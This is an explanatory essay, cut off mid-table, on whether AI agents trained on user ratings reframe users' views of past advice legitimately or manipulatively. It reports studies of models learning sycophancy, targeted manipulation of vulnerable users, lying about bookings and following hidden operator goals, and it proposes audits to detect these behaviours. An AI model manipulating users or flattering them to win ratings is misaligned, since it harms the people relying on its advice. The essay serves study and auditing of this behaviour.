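# Legitimate reframing versus manipulation of users' retrospective appraisals

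## Reframing the past in therapy, coaching and conversations with AI

A retrospective appraisal is a person's judgement, made afterwards, of how good or bad an event, a decision or a piece of help was. Someone may form one after finishing a degree or recovering from an operation, and revise it years later. Reframing can bring about such a revision by changing how someone interprets an event, and so how they feel about it. Therapists and coaches do this deliberately, often to their clients' benefit. AI systems that advise people can do the same, and their developers often train them on those people's ratings. Such a system may be rated more highly when it leads users to judge the past more favourably, so anyone who builds, audits or relies on one may have to decide whether a change of mind was help or manipulation.

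### One event, several readings

*Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) illustrates reframing with a programmer who loses a hackathon, a contest in which people build software against the clock. The programmer thinks "I am a failure", and then that a career in programming is now out of reach. This prediction is what therapists call a thinking trap, a common pattern of distorted thinking. This trap is called fortune telling because it treats the future as known. To loosen it, the programmer weighs the evidence. The loss supports the thought, but a single contest is poor evidence about a whole career. The programmer concludes, more modestly, that this was one result among many and that the next may go either way.

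The ranking has not changed, and the programmer may well still be disappointed, but they no longer draw a conclusion that the ranking never supported. Their first reading was also an interpretation, so they have not given up a fact in order to feel better.

Reframing can make that trade, though. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues describe an overly positive reframe, in which the programmer expects to win every hackathon from now on, and warn that it probably sets a person up for disappointment. Both reframes may lift the programmer's mood, but only the modest one fits the evidence.

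### From the clinic to coaching

The clinical practice goes back to Aaron Beck, an American psychiatrist who started out as a convinced psychoanalyst. He did his earliest research to confirm psychoanalytic ideas, but the results contradicted them. Beck and Fleming (2021) recount in *A Brief History of Aaron T. Beck, MD, and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* that, in psychoanalytic theory, depressed people have an innate need to suffer. Beck instead found that his patients had underlying beliefs about loss and failure, and spontaneous interpretations of events that he came to call automatic thoughts. He moved his patients from the couch to a chair and examined these thoughts with them. The treatment that grew out of this work, now known as cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), rests on the idea that people's reactions depend more on how they interpret a situation than on the situation itself.

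According to the Beck Institute's *A Life Well-Lived*, Beck helped patients weigh both the validity and the utility of a thought, meaning whether it was true and whether it did them any good. He was not simply replacing gloomy thoughts with cheerful ones. A thought may be true but useless to dwell on at three in the morning, or comforting but false. Patients also did much of the weighing themselves.

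CBT became the most heavily researched psychotherapy in the world, with more than 2,000 trials. The first major trial compared it with antidepressants in 1977, and accounts of the results differ even within the institute that Beck founded. Beck and Fleming write that CBT did better than medication. According to the institute's biography, it did equally well against depression and twice as well at preventing relapse. The trial tested a whole course of treatment, in which patients also changed what they did from day to day, so it does not establish how much of the benefit came from reframing.

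Coaching borrowed heavily from psychotherapy and applies reframing mostly to work and personal goals. The International Coaching Federation, a professional body, lists what a coach must be able to do in its *2025 ICF Core Competencies* (2025), including supporting the client "in reframing perspectives". The glossary explains this as helping the client see a situation, belief or experience in a new way, so as to discover new meaning, insight or possibilities. Under the next item, coaches should share observations "without attachment", defined as not being overly invested in specific outcomes. The federation also expects coaches to agree with clients on what would count as success and to keep coaching distinct from consulting and psychotherapy.

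Coaching as a whole seems to work. De Haan and Nilsson (2023), in *What Can We Know about the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, pooled 37 randomised trials of workplace and executive coaching with 2,528 participants and estimated a medium-sized benefit of 0.59 standard deviations. As with CBT, the estimate is for everything a coach does, not for reframing alone.

### How much reappraisal helps

Experiments on emotion come closer to isolating the technique, which psychologists in this field call cognitive reappraisal. The review *Psychological Resilience* lists "benefit finding" as another name for it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct some participants to think differently about something upsetting, give others a different instruction or none, and compare how the groups feel.

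*Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) pooled 306 experimental comparisons of strategies for regulating emotion. Strategies that change how a person thinks about a situation had an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations, which counts as small to medium. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who used such a strategy ended up closer to the intended feeling than about 64 in 100 people in the comparison group. The effect was 0.36 for reinterpreting the event itself, 0.45 for taking another perspective and 0.23 for reinterpreting one's own emotional response.

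The effect also differs by type of measurement. Penn State's textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* breaks down the same meta-analysis by outcome, with effect sizes of 0.45 for the feelings people reported and 0.55 for their behaviour, and no significant effect on physiological measures. Reappraisal thus reliably changes what people report about themselves, and a rating is one such self-report.

Reappraisal also works as a brief exercise given to large numbers of people. In *A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions to one of two short reappraisal exercises or one of two control conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reconstrual taught people to interpret the situation differently, while repurposing had them look for something good that might come of it. Both exercises reduced negative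 emotions and increased positive ones, to a similar degree. An exploratory analysis found no drop in participants' intentions to protect their health.

Reappraisal does not always work. In a 2026 experiment, *Action control in emotion regulation*, participants told to reappraise a reminder of divorce reported about the same sadness and happiness as those told to accept their feelings and those given no instructions, although the reappraisal group made faster decisions in a task immediately afterwards. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how people feel, rather than how far reappraisal changes their judgment of a decision or of whoever recommended it.

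### Training on ratings

An agent is an AI system that advises or acts for a user over time. Most agents run on a large language model, which first learns from a huge body of text and is then trained further to make it useful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People indicate which of a model's responses they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward, which is the score that training teaches an agent to raise. Developers now combine RLHF with other material, such as synthetic examples generated from written principles, but human feedback still plays a central part. This training makes whatever behaviour preceded a high score more likely to recur, even if nobody intended it and the agent has no plan to please the user.

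People usually give feedback on advice before trying it out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of RLHF to this timing. A rater at the end of a conversation has to predict how the advice will turn out, and what the agent said shapes that prediction. If an agent describes a mediocre laptop in glowing terms, the customer expects more from the laptop and gives a higher rating.

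Deployed systems show signs of this weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, partly using a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company later wrote that this may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations the researchers had flagged as having the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In their wider sample of conversations, some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and one said "it wasn't me".

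Hindsight feedback, a rating given after the person has seen how things turned out, seems like the natural remedy for guesswork. A customer who already has the laptop, for example, no longer has to guess whether it is fast enough. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They showed raters a simulated outcome before they gave a rating, and the resulting models gave more truthful advice than models trained on immediate ratings.

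Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had people rate their everyday chatbot conversations twice. A browser extension prompts users to rate a conversation on a topic such as travel, shopping or career advice right after it ends. When the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight participants completed 71 of these follow-ups over two weeks. When their trust in the earlier answer changed, it mostly fell, which participants attributed more to checking sources and revisiting their options than to the passing of time. Eight people are too few to establish how common this pattern is, but it is what one would expect if first ratings are too generous.

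Some developers train models without ratings. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains the model on the user's next message, such as a complaint or correction. It recalculates how probable each word of the model's answer would have been if the model had already seen that message, and treats a drop in probability as evidence of a mistake.

All these approaches rely on people knowing more later. Knowing the outcome protects them against a false forecast, but it does not determine how they will judge what happened. In Liang and colleagues' formal model, the conversation can distort a user's expectations, but the user's preferences stay constant. That is reasonable for a laptop purchase with a rating at the end. An agent that stays with someone for months can also talk to them between the outcome and the rating, and what it says then may directly affect how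 they judge the outcome.

A therapist might say "Look at what you learned from it" to a patient who sees nothing but waste in a failed business, and the patient might come away with a fairer view and the energy to start again. The suggestion is close to the repurposing exercise that helped people during the pandemic. If an agent's reward depends on the patient's verdict, the same sentence from the agent can raise its score while the business remains bankrupt. The patient's relief may be equally real in both cases, and a single remark can both give the patient a fairer view and raise the agent's score.

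### A career-coaching agent and a bad move

An invented case shows how hard it can be to separate legitimate reframing from manipulation. Ruth has a secure job in a hospital's planning department but finds it dull. She tells the career-coaching agent she subscribes to that she wants more responsibility but needs predictable hours because she looks after her father. A young company offers her a job with a grander title. The agent advises her to take it, without mentioning that several former employees have complained publicly about long hours there. Ruth resigns from the hospital.

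At the new job, the promised responsibility does not appear, work spills into Ruth's evenings and weekends, and the company finally cuts her position. She goes back to the agent, angry with herself and with its advice. Over several conversations, the agent tells her that she negotiated a contract for the first time in her life, that she now knows what she will not accept from an employer, that staying at the hospital would have had its own drawbacks, and that nobody could have foreseen the trouble. By the end she feels much better. The app then asks her to rate the original advice, and the firm that runs the agent uses her rating as a reward in training.

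When Ruth signed up, she agreed to coaching and ticked a box allowing the firm to use her ratings "to improve the service". Nobody told her that the agent would discuss its own advice with her before she rated it. She is now looking for work again and has to decide how much to rely on the agent when choosing her next job.

Much of this would pass for ordinary good coaching. But a human coach would normally be helping Ruth think about a decision the coach hadn't advised on, because the profession keeps coaching separate from consulting. The agent gave her the advice, then led the conversations about how it had worked out, and the agent's training depends on her rating. If her rating is higher than it would have been before those conversations, she may have stopped blaming herself for bad luck, or the agent may have talked her out of a fair complaint.

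Six tests bear on which of these happened:

1. The agent's gain: does its reward rise when Ruth judges the advice more kindly?
2. What changed: did Ruth learn something new about the events, or did she come to measure them by a different standard?
3. Accuracy: does her new account of the move fit the evidence at least as well as the old one did?
4. Consent: did she know that the agent was working on her view of the past, and for what purpose, and did she agree to it?
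5. Endorsement on reflection: would she still approve of the change once she knew how it came about and had thought it over?
6. Later decisions: does she choose her next job, and her next adviser, with better judgement than before?

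## Does the agent gain from a kinder verdict?

Most ways of examining Ruth's new view of the move take up her time and depend on her memory. It is easier to check whether the agent gains from that view, because the firm that runs the agent can use its own records without reading Ruth's messages. The firm knows which ratings count as reward, when users give them and what the agent may discuss with users beforehand.

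The answer also determines how strict the other five tests must be. If a friend with nothing at stake tells Ruth that nobody could have foreseen the trouble, she can reasonably believe it until she finds evidence against it. If the same remark comes from an adviser whose score rises when she believes it, she needs other evidence for it. Courts similarly hear testimony from interested witnesses but look for corroboration.

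### Two ways to raise a rating

Let r be the rating, o the outcome and z the user's state of mind at the moment of rating. Then

r = g(o, z)

where g stands for however the user turns the two into stars or a thumbs-up. For Ruth, o is what followed from the advice, from the lost evenings to the lost job. Her state of mind z includes what she believes about those events, her mood, what she compares them with and her goodwill towards the agent.

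The agent's behaviour, a, can affect both. A small change in behaviour changes the rating by

dr/da = (∂g/∂o)(do/da) + (∂g/∂z)(dz/da)

The agent's rating can rise through o, when better advice leads to a better outcome, or through z, when the user takes a kinder view of the same outcome. Developers want the first kind of increase, but training acts on the sum of the two because the rating doesn't record how the agent earned it.

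Which route is open depends on timing. Before Ruth left the hospital, the agent could have earned a better rating by giving better advice. After the company cut her position, the agent could no longer change how that advice had turned out, so do/da was zero and only the route through z remained. The agent could still help her find a new job, but that is not the outcome she is rating. If she rates the old advice more kindly out of gratitude for that help, the effect also goes through z.

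A change in z can be a correction rather than a distortion, because z includes beliefs, and these can be mistakenly harsh. If Ruth thinks the company cut her position because she performed badly, when it had closed the whole department, learning the truth would make her feel better and might raise her rating.

Meta has observed the route through z in real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one, and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with randomly assigned users, a chatbot trained with a small weight on these predictions received 9.7% more hearts than one trained without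 them, and a chatbot trained with a larger weight received 28% more.

The replies became more positive and bubbly but scored lower on helpfulness, especially at the larger weight. Under too much optimization pressure, the model also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so a warm goodbye drew hearts without improving the answer. The helpfulness score is a model's prediction of what paid annotators prefer, so the experiment does not establish how much worse off users were. It also concerns reactions in the moment, not retrospective appraisals. But it shows that ordinary training on a company's live product can lead a model to increase its reward through z without anyone intending it.

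### What hindsight feedback repairs

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the method that Liang and colleagues developed, ties the rating more closely to the outcome. Their main test bed is a simulated online shop. A customer needs, for instance, a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. The chatbot sees a table with each product's price and eight features, while the customer has to ask. Training then runs as follows:

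1. A large language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and either buys one of the products or leaves.
2. The same model, now acting as a world model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The simulated customer learns the result, compares the service with that of a second shop and picks the better one.
4. Some 10,000 of these comparisons serve as training data for the chatbot.

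Ordinary RLHF skips the simulated outcome, so the customer picks a shop straight after the conversation.

To see whether customers were better off, Liang and colleagues calculated a "true utility" for each one. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price at which the customer could have met the requirement, divided by the price they paid. In one set of simulations, training on immediate feedback brought average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback brought satisfaction to only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18.

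Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with one of two chatbots. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. This choice was the measure of regret.

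| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Chatbot trained with hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, those ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. The researchers assigned participants a requirement to shop for, and real buyers might have asked more questions. Still, the artificial setting does not easily explain a gap of a full point after the outcome, since both groups faced the same setting.

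The method prevents the chatbot from getting a higher rating by creating false expectations. In the formal model, a rater without hindsight averages over their own beliefs about the world, which the conversation has shaped. With hindsight, the average is taken over the world model's predictions, which developers can keep the conversation from influencing. If they do, the chatbot can't raise its rating by exaggerating. Even a mediocre world model helps, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

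Liang and colleagues also prove that it helps to let raters see more of the outcome. If they see N steps of it, the error from what they have not yet seen is at most

γ^(N+1) (R_max − R_min) / (1 − γ)

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible reward per step and γ, a number below 1, discounts later steps. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the error falls from 9 when N is 0 to about 0.05 when N is 50. The proof assumes that the rater's preferences stay the same while those steps go by. If the rater talks to the agent every week, a longer wait also brings more conversations that could change them.

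In the human study, the chatbot had no chance to talk to buyers between the two ratings. The conversation ended before the purchase, the researchers revealed the outcome, and the chatbot's replies came from a set generated in advance. z changed between the ratings because buyers learned a fact, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is a fairly clean measure of false expectations. But the study could not show what a chatbot would do if it could talk to buyers in between. It might point out, truthfully, that hardly any films come in 8K anyway, which might console the buyer and would probably raise the second rating.

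People judging in hindsight also miss whatever the outcome does not reveal. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot, which had been trained with hindsight, recommended one for $950 and called it the only match, although another with the same racks was $770. The customer got what they had asked for and never learned about the cheaper machine, so their later rating could not reflect the omission. Similarly, Ruth knows how the new job went, but not how another year at the hospital would have gone. For that, she relies mostly on the agent's claim that staying would have had its own drawbacks.

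Companies still have reasons to move towards later ratings. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should reduce the reward for empty praise, but it also increases the reward for anything that keeps users satisfied in the long term, including a kinder memory of the advice they received. A final-reward objective, which scores a whole course of events by the person's judgement at the end, would go furthest towards relying on later ratings.

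### What models learned from simulated users

An earlier set of experiments shows what training can produce when some users' ratings are easy to win in harmful ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and updated the model accordingly. They built four environments:

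- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a temptation, such as drinking or gambling, and reward replies that endorse it.
- **Booking assistance.** The booking tool fails every time. Users cannot see this, and they give poor ratings when the model admits an error.
- **Action advice.** Users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, decide, and go on rating the conversation afterwards.
- **Political questions.** Users raise a contested topic and reward agreement.

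Within a few rounds the model was encouraging addictions, reporting bookings that did not exist, leaving out the dangers of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme political views. Some of this was straightforward reframing. When a simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it, the model replied that this was not stealing but "borrowing against your future winnings".

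Action advice is closest to Ruth's case, because the agent can still speak after the user has acted and before the last rating. But the researchers made the harmful choice feel good at first, so the model could earn more reward by steering the decision itself. They mainly measured how often users made that choice, and did not set out to test how a model would talk about a choice that had already gone badly.

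In a further experiment with therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and notes on their background hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. When half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, the model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. An average over all users can therefore look healthy while the agent treats a small group very badly. An auditor of the career-coaching agent needs to know how it treats people in Ruth's position, who are upset, out of work and inclined to trust it, not only that most users get good advice.

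Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests. Having a second model veto harmful conversations before training often helped, but in booking assistance the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter can catch a false statement more easily than a question meant to discourage the user. Everything the agent told Ruth was closer to the question about the weather than to the lies about bookings.

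Williams and colleagues also let the trained model reason in private before it answered, and it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They point out that such reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. An agent's own explanation of why it reframed something therefore cannot rule out manipulation.

These are old experiments on small models, with simulated users and some deliberately unrealistic features. They show that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they cannot show how often this happens in products.

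### A reward that permits harm without forcing it

In a direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of different sizes in three of the four environments, leaving out booking assistance. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and whether this gap grew with model size.

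In therapy talk, larger models behaved better, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and the gap. In action advice and political questions they behaved worse, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. The instructions partly explain this difference, since larger models no longer did worse in action advice when Eshuijs and colleagues told the models that they were therapists. The protection came from safety training rather than size, since two mid-sized models without that training exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

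Their analysis of the rewards bears directly on Ruth's agent. In therapy talk, models reached high rewards with both harmful and safe replies. Asking the user a question, for example, is harmless, and it raised the reward in both advice environments. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the reward permits harmful behaviour without forcing it. Within each family of models, however, the one that earned the highest reward also did the most harm, so there was a real incentive to do harm. The models' initial behaviour gave little warning, since several started with no gap between the two kinds of user and ended with a large one.

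An agent that gains from a kinder verdict may therefore still be reframing honestly. A simpler reason the gain cannot prove manipulation is that Ruth's rating feeds into training whatever the agent says to her, so the gain is present whether its remarks are fair or manipulative. The gain does change the starting estimate of how likely it is that the agent has manipulated her, but any further change has to come from evidence about the conversations.

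### Therapists profit from satisfied clients too

Human helpers also gain from kinder verdicts. A client who has made peace with a bad year may book more sessions and recommend the therapist to friends, but few people would call therapy manipulative for that reason. A gain alone does not prove manipulation, since by that standard most therapists would be manipulative.

Evidence from health services suggests that rewarding a measured result can improve the records without improving care. *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care* describes "gaming", in which people find ways to maximise measured results without achieving what the measure was for. In one study it reports, medical practices that received bonuses recorded smoking status for more patients but gave no more advice on quitting. According to *Beyond Measurement and Reward*, when the US Medicare agency stopped paying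 for certain mishaps, such as objects left inside patients after surgery, recorded cases fell by half within three months, but other clinical data showed no reduction.

Patients' own reports are closer to Ruth's rating. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* recounts that Medicare used to include patients' pain scores in its payments to hospitals, but stopped because of growing concern that this encouraged doctors to over-prescribe opioids. In *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021) studied a US scheme that let practices choose whether patient surveys would count towards their pay. Practices that had already scored well were more likely to include them. Compulsory publication of the survey results was not associated with better patient experiences.

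The evidence on mental health care is thinner. *Mental health outcome measures in the Australian context* warns that when outcome measures are used as performance indicators, they can shift attention from the client to the measure. *Using Patient‐Reported Information to Improve Clinical Practice* notes that there is little experience with paying clinicians based on what patients report, and that strong financial incentives for clinical outcomes may damage parts of the relationship that patients value. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service*, a British analysis of a psychological therapy service, repeats well-known stories about hospital targets, including one about patients who waited in ambulances so that the official waiting time would not start. It still sees no reason in principle why well-designed payments should not improve treatment.

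Money can distort how professionals collect and report verdicts. This research documents selective reporting and flattering records, which are different from therapists talking clients into higher scores. It supports treating a gain from a kinder verdict as a warning sign in humans too, but not as proof of manipulation.

The agent's gain depends much more on the verdict than a therapist's does, which makes the comparison with therapists less reassuring. A therapist who tells a client something unwelcome may lose that client but carry on practising in the same way. Training on ratings changes the agent itself, and it draws on far more conversations than any therapist will have, so even a slight advantage for flattering remarks can add up. Supervisors, professional rules and a reputation among colleagues also discourage therapists from flattering clients. An agent has such checks only if its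 developers build them in.

One way to manage the conflict is to reward something other than the verdict. *The Reinforcing Therapist Performance (RTP) experiment* describes a plan for a trial that pays therapists for demonstrating competence in a particular treatment and delivering enough of it. A coaching agent's developers could likewise reward it for checking an employer's record before recommending a job. The agent might still find ways to game the reward, but the reward would no longer depend on Ruth's opinion of the advice.

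### How tight the link is

The more closely the reward depends on the verdict, the stricter the later tests should be. In Ruth's case the dependence is about as close as it can be. The firm could loosen it by asking for her rating before the agent discusses the outcome with her, or by combining ratings with other signals. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward built from several user behaviours at different delays instead of a single positive reaction, which makes it easier to notice when a model is exploiting one of them. For example, it would be worth investigating if a career coach's ratings kept rising while its users left their new jobs sooner and sooner.

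A firm may truthfully say that it does not train on ratings and still use them to choose between versions of a model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback served as a reward in training a GPT-4o update and also influenced the decision to release it. Some expert testers felt that the update's behaviour was slightly off, but its test results looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, then had to withdraw it within days. When developers keep the version users prefer, they also keep whatever made users prefer it. An auditor should therefore ask how ratings affect both training and the choice of model.

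An agent that receives no reward may still be manipulating the user, because its operator may have something to gain. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden instruction, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

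Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's choice when instructed to. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Customers may not notice the push. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective multiplied people's odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, and people still rated those advisers as helpful. If the career coach's operator has told it to keep subscribers happy with past advice, Ruth has the same reason for caution as she would if her rating were the coach's reward.

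### Two checks on the agent's behaviour

Once a gain is established, two checks can show whether it affects what the agent says. Both require access to the agent but not to Ruth.

One test is whether the agent offers the same reframing when no rating follows, and Jiang and colleagues' method is a good template for it. They first asked each model 20 times, with no hidden goal, which of two options it would recommend, and kept only the situations in which it clearly favoured one. They then gave it the goal of recommending the other option, so any rise in recommendations for that option had to come from the goal. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed this option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. It reached 69.3% when the instructions also promised 100 points for success and told the model to think about what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

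To test Ruth's agent, an auditor would replay the same history many times. In half the runs, the agent would have reason to expect a rating of its old advice, and in the other half it would be clear that none was coming. The auditor would then compare how often the agent tells Ruth that nobody could have foreseen the trouble. If that happens far more often when the agent expects a rating, the expectation is probably the cause, because her situation is the same in every run.

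The opposite result is weaker evidence. A tester can remove the 100 points in Jiang and colleagues' experiment by deleting a line from the instructions. But habits from training stay in the model after the ratings stop, so an agent that has learned to talk up its past advice may do so in every conversation, rated or not. It is better to compare the agent with a version of the same model that was never trained on retrospective ratings. If that version consoles Ruth in the same way, the consolation probably does not come from the reward.

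A fair adviser should sometimes offer a reframing that lowers its own score. Some users blame themselves for a failure that the agent's advice caused, and others thank the agent for what was good luck. In both cases, a more accurate view of the past would reduce the agent's rating. An auditor can write a set of such cases and count how often the agent offers that view unprompted. It might tell Ruth, for example, that she had asked for predictable hours and that it should have looked into the company's hours before recommending the job.

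Admitting fault can also win people over, so it does not necessarily lower the agent's rating. If the firm uses a model to predict ratings, the auditor can test this by having the model score the reply with and without the admission. The admission counts as evidence in the agent's favour only if it lowers the predicted rating.

Some agents are simply gentle about everything, and a count of kind remarks would wrongly condemn them. Jiang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by pairing each message from a vulnerable customer with one that stated the opposite, for instance that money was no issue. Here the natural pair is Ruth's story as it happened and the same story with a friend as the source of the advice. Let k be the share of runs in which the agent gives the kinder reading of the advice. The effect of the agent's own stake is then

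D = (k_own, rated − k_own, unrated) − (k_friend, rated − k_friend, unrated)

Suppose the agent excuses its own advice in 80% of runs when a rating is due and 50% when it is not, and excuses the friend's advice in 55% and 50%. D is then 25 percentage points, which general gentleness cannot explain. If D is close to zero, the expectation of a rating is not making the agent any easier on its own advice than on a friend's. However, a habit of favoring its own advice equally in rated and unrated conversations would cancel out of the formula. To detect such a habit, the auditor needs the version of the model that never trained on the ratings.

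The agent's conversations with Ruth are only weak evidence that it favored itself. It offered her four consolations, none of which involved criticizing its own advice. But four remarks to one person are too few to show a pattern, and Ruth was so angry with herself that she may well have needed comfort first. It would be more informative to see how the agent talks to users who blame it too little.

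## What exactly changed in the person's judgement?

The agent's four consolations bear on different parts of Ruth's judgement. The first, that nobody could have foreseen the trouble, is a factual claim, and the public complaints from former employees count against it. The second, that the hospital would have had its own drawbacks, changes what she compares the new job with. The other two, that she negotiated a contract for the first time and that she now knows what she will not accept from an employer, give the episode a meaning. The agent never mentions how she felt during the evenings she lost to work, but her memory of those may also soften as she goes over the story.

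### Four parts of a verdict

The equation for Ruth's rating used a single variable, z, for her whole state of mind. An auditor needs to split z into at least four parts.

| What can change | How it might change for Ruth | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about what happened | "Nobody could have known about the hours" | Records and what was public at the time |
| Memory of how it felt | "The evenings weren't so bad" | What she said or wrote at the time |
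| The standard applied | "What a job teaches me matters more than its hours" | The priorities she stated earlier |
| The meaning given to it | "It taught me to stand up for myself" | The facts this relies on, and what she does next |

Her mood and her goodwill towards the agent also affect her rating, but they can change without altering her view of the move. Asking her again on an ordinary day would reduce their influence.

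The later tests apply differently to each part. Accuracy matters most for beliefs, since Ruth can look up whether the complaints were public before she resigned. She can also be wrong about how she felt, but only she witnessed it, so the best evidence is what she said at the time. She can't look up whether predictable hours matter more than responsibility, so if her standard changed, it is more useful to ask whether she knew the agent was working on her priorities and whether she would approve of the change on reflection. Her approval matters much less for beliefs, because she may be glad to think that nobody could have known about the hours even though the complaints were public.

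What an experience meant is partly a matter of fact and partly a personal judgement. We can check that Ruth negotiated her contract, but it is for her to decide whether that makes up for a lost job. Her later decisions are often the best evidence of what the experience meant to her. If she really has learned what she will not accept, she should be quicker to ask the next employer about evenings and weekends.

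A person's belief about an event can change more than their memory of it. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, researchers led 20 people to remember performing actions they had never performed, and later told them the truth. Their belief that they had performed the actions fell by 1.16 standard deviations, while their memory of doing so fell by 0.84. Correcting Ruth's belief about the complaints might likewise leave a rosier memory of the job in place.

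### How a new reading reaches memory

People partly reconstruct what they remember. Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *Why do prospective and retrospective measures of maltreatment differ?*, trace this idea to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who suggested that people piece a memory together from fragments of the past, guided by what they now know and believe. If Ruth has come to see the job as a useful lesson, she may fill gaps in her memory of it with details that fit that view, even if what she has stored hasn't changed.

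A new interpretation may also change the stored memory. According to a theory that Coleman and colleagues describe, recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, and the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. While the memory is unstable, new information can enter it, and the person later recalls the updated version. An ordinary coaching conversation follows this order, because the client tells the story before the coach offers another way of seeing it.

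If a person's current view affects only how they recall something, their recollection should shift back when the view does. Coleman and colleagues cite a study in which people with depression described their parents more negatively than others did, while people who had recovered described them much as people who had never been depressed did. The effect on recall therefore seems temporary. If a view changes the memory itself, that change could remain after the person no longer holds the view.

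Revising a memory does not necessarily make it less accurate. Coleman and colleagues note that teenagers and adults may come to recognise that a relationship they thought was normal in childhood was abusive. In such cases, their earlier judgement was mistaken.

### What people keep and what they add

*Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory* (Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) tested whether looking for something good in a bad memory changes the memory. In the first experiment, 102 people each wrote about 12 negative events from their own lives and rated how each one made them feel, from −5 to 5. One group then wrote about positive aspects of each event, such as something they had learned from it. A second group wrote about negative aspects, a third wrote about neutral ones, such as the date and place, and a fourth did an unrelated task with arrows.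 A week later, everyone described and rated the same events again, without being asked to look for anything positive.

Feelings improved more in the positive group than in the other three groups, by 0.64 to 0.81 standard deviations, but the positive group's descriptions of the events did not become significantly more positive than the other groups'. Within the positive group, the people whose feelings improved most also tended to describe the events more positively than before.

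The second experiment followed 91 people for two months. About half looked for positive meaning in 10 negative memories, and the rest simply recalled theirs again. Both groups came to feel better about the events as time passed, but the positive group improved more, by 0.50 standard deviations after a week and 0.53 after two months. Two coders also worked out where the details in the later accounts came from. For the positive group, the shares were as follows:

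| Origin of the details | After one week | After two months |
|---|---|---|
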